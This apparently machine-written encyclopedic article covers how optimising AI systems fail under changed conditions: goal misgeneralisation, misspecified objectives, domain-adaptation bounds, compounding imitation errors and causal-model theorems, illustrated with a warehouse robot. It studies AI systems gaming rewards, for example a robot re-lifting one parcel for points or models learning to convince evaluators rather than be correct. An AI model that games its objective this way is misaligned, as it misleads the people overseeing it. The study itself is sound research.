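# Robustness of optimising AI systems in unpredictable operating environments

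## Policies, objectives, purposes and changed conditions

Many AI systems get their behaviour from optimisation. Engineers choose a number to raise or lower, such as a count of successes or an error rate, and a training procedure adjusts the system in many small steps until the number is about as good as the procedure can make it. The result may be a program that steers a car, ranks loan applications or operates a computer on someone's behalf. Such a system is robust if it still does what people wanted when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in. Systems often fail to do this, and the causes differ enough that a fix for one can be useless against another.

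### A robot that moves parcels

In a hypothetical warehouse, a wheeled robot carries parcels from the shelves to a dispatch bay, where vans collect them. Several times a second, the robot's computer receives a description of the situation (camera images, wheel speeds, battery charge) and sends a command to the motors. The situation is called the state, $s$, and the command is called the action, $a$. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are written $\theta$.

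The engineers also need a measure of success. Suppose the robot earns one point, called a reward, each time it sets a parcel down in the bay. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total of points, and later points usually count for slightly less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each time step and $\gamma$ is the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel that arrives a hundred steps after another counts for about 0.37 times as much. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries different actions, and the training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to make the actions that led to more reward more probable. This is reinforcement learning, and the expected total is its objective, meaning the measurable quantity that training raises or lowers. Engineers train prediction systems in much the same way, except that training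 lowers an error score instead of raising a reward.

The purpose is the outcome people wanted when they chose the objective. The warehouse's owner wants customers to get the right goods, unbroken and on time, but the reward includes none of that. The engineers chose to reward the number of parcels in the bay because it is easy to measure and normally rises when customers are well served.

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and someone still has to find it. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*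 (2022) formally separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which does the learning, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. For example, the owner of a warehouse reads customer complaints that the robot's cameras never show.

People worried about this gap long before such robots existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that when machines act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not just something that resembles it.

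That line is a warning about badly chosen objectives, but the same article also touches on changed conditions. The checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, but they were clumsy in the endgame. Most kept one strategy throughout, and a way of valuing pieces that suits a crowded board is no longer relevant on a nearly empty one. Wiener also ruled out programming a machine for push-button war from real experience, partly because the techniques of war would change before enough experience accumulated.

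### When conditions change

The training distribution is the range of situations that a system went through in training, together with how often each occurred. Distribution shift is any difference between that and the situations the system meets in use. For a system that predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$, it means

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Suppose the parcel robot has a component that takes a camera image of a parcel, $x$, and predicts whether the contents are fragile, $y$. The joint probability equals both $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and in each product one factor can change while the other stays the same.

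The warehouse may take on a new client whose boxes are white instead of brown. This changes the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, but not the relation $P(y \mid x)$ between a box's appearance and its contents. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule for correct answers is the same, but the program was trained only on photographs.

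Or the outcome frequencies $P(y)$ change. In December the share of fragile parcels rises from 5% to 20%, though fragile parcels look the way they always did, so $P(x \mid y)$ is fixed. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a fashion dataset built for studying such changes, uses the name target shift. The effect is easy to underrate. Say the component flags 90% of fragile parcels and, by mistake, 10% of the others. In an ordinary month a flagged parcel is fragile with probability

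$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

In December the same calculation gives 0.69. If the robot slows down only for parcels that are more likely than not to be fragile, it should slow down for flagged parcels in December but not in an ordinary month, even though the camera and the network work as before.

The relation $P(y \mid x)$ can also change on its own. If a glassmaker starts shipping in the plain brown boxes that used to hold books, the correct label for an image of such a box changes from "sturdy" to "fragile", and nothing in last year's images indicates the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this concept shift and ranks it as the hardest case for any model that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned.

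A system that acts has a further exposure, since its actions have consequences that can change too. On a freshly polished floor the same braking command at the same speed leaves the robot half a metre further on than it did in training. In symbols, the dynamics have changed:

$$P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, a) \neq P_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the starting situation, the way a situation turns into sensor readings, the hardware and software that execute the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. Any of them may change between training and use, or midway through use.

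Wibowo and colleagues define a shift more narrowly than the definition above, because they require one of these mechanisms to differ. If the robot becomes so quick that it empties a shelf, which never happened in training, they would not call that a shift, because the robot brought about the unfamiliar situation itself and the building is unchanged. The distinction matters little to the people who rely on the robot, so the broader definition is more useful here.

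Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a shift that is hard to detect. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera. "Left" still appears in 70% of the first images, so a check on those images alone would not detect the shift until the agent moved. None of the studies they selected tested a change in the sensing mechanism or in the execution of the policy, and no method performed best under every change in their own experiments and the published benchmarks. A claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies the shift.

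### Three ways to fail

Suppose the engineers train the parcel robot in a simulated warehouse. Shelves, obstacles and parcels vary from run to run, but the dispatch bay is always at the north wall. Then they put the robot to work in real buildings.

In one case, the robot meets a floor that cleaners have just polished. It overshoots its turns, drops parcels and ends up wedged against a shelf. This is a capability failure, in which the system loses its skill in the new conditions and acts ineffectively. Engineers can use ordinary remedies, such as adding slippery floors to the simulation, fitting better wheels, or keeping the robot off wet and polished floors. Makers of driverless cars similarly limit their cars to stated roads and weather, called the operational design domain.

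In another building the floor is fine but the bay is at the south wall. The robot weaves between the forklifts, carries the parcels to the north wall and stacks them there, which earns no reward. The engineers' reward was correct, but the bay was at the north wall in every training run, so "put it in the bay" and "put it by the north wall" earned identical points. The north wall is a proxy, a feature or measure that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation is the failure in which a system trained on a correct objective keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues a goal nobody intended.

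Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including a game-playing agent that ran past a coin once the coin had been moved. They suggest two preconditions: training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change, and a proxy must track the reward in training but diverge from it afterwards. Neither is unusual in practical problems. Even when both hold, the failure is not certain, because much depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

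Langosco and colleagues distinguish skilled pursuit of the wrong goal from mere malfunction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent optimises some reward and one in which it is an arbitrary program that optimises nothing. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when the true reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed path more probable. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the system still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would be enough to make it perform well. The two definitions can therefore lead to different diagnoses. If the robot's cameras cannot make out a bay in the glare of the south windows, Langosco and colleagues could still diagnose a wrong goal, while Shah and colleagues would see a failure of capability.

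The remedy is to train the system in situations where the goal and the proxy call for different actions, here simulated warehouses with the bay in different places. Adding a million more warehouses with the bay at the north wall would not help. Shah and colleagues point out that choosing these situations is difficult because countless features stay constant throughout any training, and engineers have to guess which of them will change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method that does not require engineers to know the proxy in advance, but assumes they can train in the situations that expose it and that the reward is reliable there.

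A misspecified objective rewards the wrong thing even when the system achieves it fully. If the parcel robot earns a point whenever a parcel touches down in the bay, it can score highly by lifting and setting down the same parcel all day while the vans leave empty. This can happen even in the building the engineers trained it for. More training only makes the robot better at earning points this way, so someone has to change the reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a misspecified objective, which is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, which can arise when an objective is merely underspecified, so that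 several goals fit it equally well on the training data.

A failure caused by a bad objective can look like one caused by unfamiliar conditions, because a bad objective may do no harm until conditions change. Suppose the robot trains only on books and learns to throw its parcels into the loading bay, which is quick and breaks nothing. When glassware arrives, the robot throws that too and breaks it. The fault is in the objective rather than the training data, because the robot still gets a full point for every smashed vase. Wiener's bottle factory is a similar case, since maximum output was a reasonable target only while the bottles sold.

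Applying the original reward to the system's behaviour in the new conditions can help show whether the objective or the policy failed. A high score for a bad outcome suggests a fault in the objective, while a low score suggests a fault in the policy and raises the question of whether the system acted with skill. This check works only if someone can still compute the reward. Shah and colleagues could not classify the case of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store, because the people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the harmful answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when engineers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

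Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. This argument addresses how severe failures can be, but not how often they happen. A heavy robot that slides on a wet floor can also kill someone, even though the accident doesn't result from pursuing a wrong goal.

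### What a trained policy contains

A trained policy stores the behaviour that scored well in training, but does not necessarily store the reason people wanted that behaviour. The claim sometimes made, that a trained system has no representation of its purpose, is too strong.

The reason lies in how training selects a policy. Shah and colleagues describe it as choosing a setting of $\theta$ by a score $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$, where $f_\theta$ is the network's behaviour and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ the training data. That expression has no term for the purpose. If two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ behave equally well on the training data, they score the same, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. Which one training selects depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training method, and on chance. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization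 target*, objects for a related reason to the common view of reward as a goal given to the agent. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computation came before it. For the parcel robot, that might be a routine for recognising the bay or a routine for heading north.

A policy may still represent a purpose. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people give their reasons, and those reasons can affect the models' later behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on texts that explained different values, then gave all of them identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models then showed different values on subjects the examples had never covered, such as art and transport, each in line with the explanation it had received. The explanations therefore partly determined what the models learned from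 the examples.

An AI system can have relevant information without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic on a user who liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant has information that she now prefers video calls, but it still books a restaurant.

### What different evidence can answer

Mathematical theory can establish what a given kind of training leaves undetermined, under stated assumptions, but not how often real systems go wrong. Controlled experiments can show that a failure happens and what causes it, because the experimenter made the change. They are a poor guide to frequency, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own examples, many of which they designed to produce the failure. Comparisons of field results with developers' figures measure how much performance drops in real use, usually without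 isolating the cause. Incident reports give the sequence of events in particular failures, but seldom the number of hours of operation without one. Operating statistics supply that information and can put limits on a failure rate as long as conditions stay similar. Systematic searches and formal proofs address whether a failure exists within a described set of situations. Runtime monitors, which are separate checks on a system while it operates, are tested on whether they detect when it has left that set. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to combine these kinds of evidence, and much of the doubt lies in how they are combined. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before deployment often fail to predict how general-purpose AI behaves in the real world.

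## Theory of what training can and cannot tell about behaviour in new conditions

Learning theory can put an upper limit on how often a predictor will err in a new setting. One of the limit's three parts usually depends on the correct answers in that setting, which engineers seldom have in advance. Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions about how a system's actions affect what it encounters next, what it has learned about causes, and which goal it pursues.

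### An upper limit on errors in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter. A company trains the filter on the mail of its current users, the source domain, and then gives it to a new user, the target domain, whose mail is different. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the share of source inputs that a classifier $h$ gets wrong and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for the share of target inputs. For every classifier in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that training can choose from,

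$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The middle term is a distance between the two sets of inputs. Half this distance is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often a pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. Engineers can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

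To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds the rate in the old domain by at most half the distance, and in the old domain they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If the parcel robot's fragility detector errs on 2% of training images, half the distance is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.03, it will err on at most 10% of images in the new building. The bound guarantees nothing once the right-hand side reaches 1, because an error rate can never exceed 1. This happens easily, for example with the client whose boxes are white instead of brown. A flexible neural network has two settings that agree on every brown box and disagree on every white one, so half the distance is 1. The detector may still do well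 on white boxes, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error rate.

The glassmaker who ships in plain brown boxes causes the opposite problem. Suppose these boxes make up 30% of parcels in both years, but always held books last year and hold glass this year. The images are the same, so the distance is zero. But any classifier gives the same answer for the same image, so it must be wrong about these boxes in one of the two years, and $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. A detector that made no errors last year now errs on 30% of parcels. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when $\lambda$ is large, nobody can hope to find a good classifier for the new domain by training only on the old one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new domain. The engineers may therefore not find out in time that $\lambda$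 is large.

With finite samples the bound has a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, $d$ measures how flexible the class of classifiers is (its VC dimension), and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For $d$ equal to one million, which is modest for a neural network, this term alone stays above 1 until the engineers have nearly 700 million images from each building. For large networks, the theorem is therefore better at identifying what matters than at producing a usable number.

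### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A robot's actions affect its next camera image, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message does not change the next message. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied how this feedback affects imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions.

Suppose engineers record a skilled operator driving the parcel robot and train a policy that departs from the operator's choice in one recorded situation in a thousand, so $\epsilon = 0.001$. A delivery takes $T = 100$ steps. If each mistake were an isolated event, the expected number per delivery would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$. But the recordings contain only situations that the operator got into, and the operator never clipped a shelf. Once the policy does clip one, it is in a situation that the recordings do not cover, and its measured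 error rate no longer applies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Here $T^2\epsilon = 10$, a hundred times the naive figure.

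That worst case can occur. The rate $\epsilon$ is an average over the delivery, so 0.001 could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. If that mistake ruins the whole delivery, one delivery in ten has a cost of 100, and the average cost is 10. Less contrived cases come within a factor of about two. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the previous one, but in use has only its own last prediction as input. With the same $\epsilon$ and $T$, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong predictions. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rises to 1,000, which is the highest possible cost, so it gives no information.

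How quickly costs grow depends on whether someone could undo a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. If the operator could always recover the robot at a cost of 5, the bound is 0.5. If clipping a shelf leaves the robot permanently stuck, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 10.

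Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger to get a low error rate in those situations. Engineers run the current policy, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. It needs an expert who can answer for strange situations and a place where early policies can crash without doing harm. A working warehouse, unlike a game, may not be such a place.

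More recordings of good driving cannot replace this kind of practice. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot's sensors miss things that a person sees. Such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious.

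### Predicting a system from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer can use a system's past behaviour to predict which action it will choose after a particular change. The paper's assumptions favour the observer. The system has an internal causal model, a description of which variables affect which that can be used to work out the effects of a change, and it always takes the best action according to that model. Under training conditions, the model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every action, a property the paper calls grounding. The observer has full statistics on actions and results but cannot look inside the system.

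Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, $Z$, which is either 0 or 1, and on hidden traits that divide patients into five equally common types. Doctors consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. The table gives two causal models the system might have learned, with 1 for a successful treatment and 0 for a failure.

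| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Training, both models (A / B) | First model, $Z$ fixed at 1 (A / B) | Second model, $Z$ fixed at 1 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match the training data exactly, and both lead the system to prefer B in training. With the second drug, a system with the first model still chooses B, while a system with the second model switches to A. The models differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training, so the data contain no information about how these patients respond at that value.

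Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a treatment when the change fixes a variable at a known value. The observer counts each treatment's successes among patients who already had that value, then assumes that the rival treatment fails for everyone else and that the treatment in question works for everyone else. If the rival still does better, the system will not choose the treatment in question. If no rival does better, that treatment is the best choice under at least one model that fits the data, so the observer cannot rule it out.

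In the example, 40% of all patients have $Z = 1$ and succeed on B, and 20% have $Z = 1$ and succeed on A. The other 60% of patients never had $Z = 1$. B's worst-case success rate minus A's best-case rate is therefore $0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$, and A's worst-case rate minus B's best-case rate is $0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$. The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these differences is above zero, so the observer can rule out neither. The observations still narrow the possibilities a little, since both differences would be $-1$ without them. If 90% of patients had had $Z = 1$ in training, a lead of more than 10 percentage points in these successes, measured as a share of all patients, would have been enough to rule out the other treatment.

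Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, Bellot and colleagues calculate that the two numbers fall to about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. If people tell the system that something about certain variables has changed but not what, both numbers are $-1$ whatever the training data, and the observer cannot rule out any action. Experience in several environments and outside knowledge of which variables share hidden causes both make prediction easier.

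The system may still choose well, because the result concerns all the models that fit the data, and a real training method may favour some of them. But the system's designers lack the same information as the observer, because both models also fit the data the system learned from. If patients respond as in the first model and the system has learned the second, it will give A to people on the second drug, and 20% of them will recover when 80% could have.

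### What a robust system must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if a system's decisions are close to optimal across a large enough set of shifts in its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure performance by regret, $\delta$, the amount by which the system's expected utility falls short of the best policy's. If regret is zero under every shift in the set, the system's policy determines the causal model exactly, except in finely tuned environments. For small regret, the possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing from the model.

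The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a robot has no image of a parcel and slows down when the parcel is more likely than not to be fragile. Someone tells it that, with probability $p$, a thief has swapped the contents for glass. If the robot drives fast when $p$ is below 0.375 and slows down when $p$ is above it, then the ordinary share of fragile parcels, $q$, satisfies $0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5$, so $q = 0.2$. The robot's policy therefore contains the value of $q$, even if nobody can find it in the network. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of changes to recover all the probabilities and causal links among the variables that affect the utility, including variables the system never observes.

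Causal direction matters here as well as correlation. Packers put warning stickers on fragile parcels, and the records would look the same if stickers made parcels fragile. If someone tells the robot that a prankster has put a sticker on every box, it should ignore the stickers, and it can do so reliably only if its policy reflects the right causal direction. Richens and Everitt point out that joint data on the two variables do not in general reveal that direction. Learning to handle such shifts therefore requires further data or assumptions.

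The theorem depends on strong conditions. The system must be robust to shifts in every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. These shifts can fix a variable, move it by a set amount or otherwise remap it, and can occur alone or in random mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that systems robust to fewer shifts have learned correspondingly less. They also assume that the system knows which shift has occurred. This strengthens the conclusion, because adapting without that information is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. The utility function is known and fixed. The system's decisions do not affect the environment, which is a reasonable assumption for a system that labels parcels but not for one that carries them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan that extends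 the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

The theorem implies that a robust system must have learned a causal model, but it does not guarantee that training will produce one. Where the training data fit two causal models, as in the medical example, a system may lack the knowledge it needs however long it trains on those data.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. By offering it choices between two goals and noting which one it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

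$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 51$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the error is at most about 0.105. Agents that handle longer sequences must have more accurate models, while an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model at all. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

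This result has limited use for safety for two reasons. First, for an event with a probability of 0.001, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. A capable agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, which are often the ones that matter in an accident. Second, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the transition probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, a robot could carry out every errand in its own warehouse without its policy determining whether fragility causes stickers or the reverse.

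All these theorems begin with a fixed list of variables. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that a shift which adds new variables does not fit naturally into their framework. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of reinforcement learning, whose standard mathematics assumes that a system will be used in the environment it was trained in and that this environment will not change. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can express in probabilities, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and argue that optimising hard against the anticipated risks may make a system more brittle against the rest. They draw partly on an analogy with evolution, which produced zebra mussels that thrived in the Great Lakes after crossing from Europe in ships' ballast tanks. The mussels are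 one of the successes, though, and the example doesn't show how many transplanted species died out. The criticism still matters for the positive guarantees, which may fail if the list of variables is incomplete. The negative results are safer, because extra unlisted variables do not make a system easier to predict.

### Why a correct model does not settle the goal

Even if a robust system must have a good model of the world, the theorems do not show that it must also have learned what its job is for. Friedl and colleagues note that Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given, while a real system may have internalised a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training.

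Friedl and colleagues define this situation precisely. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of training distributions, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ another objective. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between the two if, for every $\sigma \in \mathcal{S}$,

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}]$$

This means that exactly the same policies are best for both objectives in every training distribution. Some such ambiguity is always present and harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. It becomes dangerous when the objectives diverge substantially, meaning that under some possible shift every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ is very poor for $U$. For the parcel robot trained only with north-wall bays, the objectives "in the bay" and "by the north wall" have the same best policies in training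 but diverge substantially under some possible shift.

Their Lemma 1 then follows almost directly. If a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, it may return one that is optimal for $U$ in training and for $\tilde{U}$ elsewhere, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The lemma gives no probability for this outcome, and the biases of a real training method might favour either goal. The evidence that agents sometimes pursue the proxy comes from experiments, such as the one in which Langosco and colleagues saw an agent run past the coin.

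A better causal model does not help with this problem. The robot could correctly model where the bay is, how the vans load and which customers are waiting, and still take every parcel to the north wall. Richens and Everitt also prove, as the converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for any utility function over the modelled variables. This includes the wrong utility function, so a robot with a better model would reach the north wall more reliably.

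An observer's predictions are also weaker when the AI may be pursuing the wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, which registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the real marker does. The numbers $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ then fall to $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, both numbers fall to $-1$.

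Training in situations where the two goals require different actions removes the ambiguity only if engineers can score the behaviour correctly in those situations, and sometimes they cannot. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer cannot label such code correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents is not guaranteed to produce one that reports what its own model implies. They suggest using methods that examine a network's internals as a source of feedback, but leave open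 whether this would solve the problem.

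## Theory of objectives that leave out part of their purpose

A system that learns its objective perfectly can still do harm if the objective leaves out something people care about. Contracts have the same weakness, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares contract drafters with AI designers, who leave out part of their goals when they turn them into a reward function and a learning algorithm. Whether the omission matters depends on what the system can sacrifice to score higher and how bad the neglected part can get.

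### What happens to the things nobody listed

Suppose the parcel robot has 100 hours of work to divide between fast delivery, $a$, and careful handling, $b$, and that the true value of its work is

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 100$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either task adds less value than the one before. An even split gives the highest possible value, $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. If the engineers reward only $\sqrt{a}$, the robot spends every hour on speed and the value is 10, the lowest possible value when all the hours are used.

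The optimisation does harm only in its later stages. If the robot starts with 10 hours on speed and 90 on care, the value is 12.6. As optimisation moves hours from care to speed, the value rises to 14.1 at the even split, then falls to 12.6 at 90 hours on speed and 10 at 100 hours. The reward rises throughout. Engineers who compared it with customer satisfaction early on would see both improve.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ increases with each of them. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states $s$ are feasible, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective covers only $J < L$ of the attributes. If optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could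 lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

This does no harm if the value of the robot's work is $a + b$, because an hour moved from care to speed then loses exactly what it gains, and the value stays at 100. The main theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited harm: for every utility level $u$, the states that are feasible and at least as good as $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete objective brings utility down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, at least one incomplete objective can avoid this outcome. The condition is typically met through diminishing returns like those in the warehouse example.

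The proviso about how far an attribute can fall is important. Care cannot drop below zero hours, so in the square-root example the loss stops at 4.1. If $\ln b$ replaces $\sqrt{b}$, there is no such limit, because $\ln b$ falls indefinitely as $b$ approaches zero. The final value is then about 5.4 if at least a hundredth of an hour of care is guaranteed, and about −3.8 if the guaranteed minimum is a millionth of an hour. Changed conditions can also let an attribute fall further, as when the robot that learned to throw parcels of books has to carry glass.

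Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. This is the warehouse example with four goods instead of two. The best possible total is 20, but a system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality ends with a total of 14.1 and none of the other two goods. The theorem assumes that the system maximises its objective. Real training usually stops earlier, and the theorem does not show when gains turn into losses.

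Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is hard because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has a list of them. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, rewarding whatever currently adds most value per unit of resources. In the warehouse, they would reward speed until the 50-hour point and then stop. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not hinder them from changing its objective.

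### Treating the written reward as evidence

Revising an objective requires someone to notice the omission. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, also called inverse reward design, that instead makes the robot uncertain about what the reward's author may have left out. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about.

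A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward as an observation about what Alice wanted, made with particular maps in mind. They assume that she was likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produced good behaviour, by her real standards, on those maps:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

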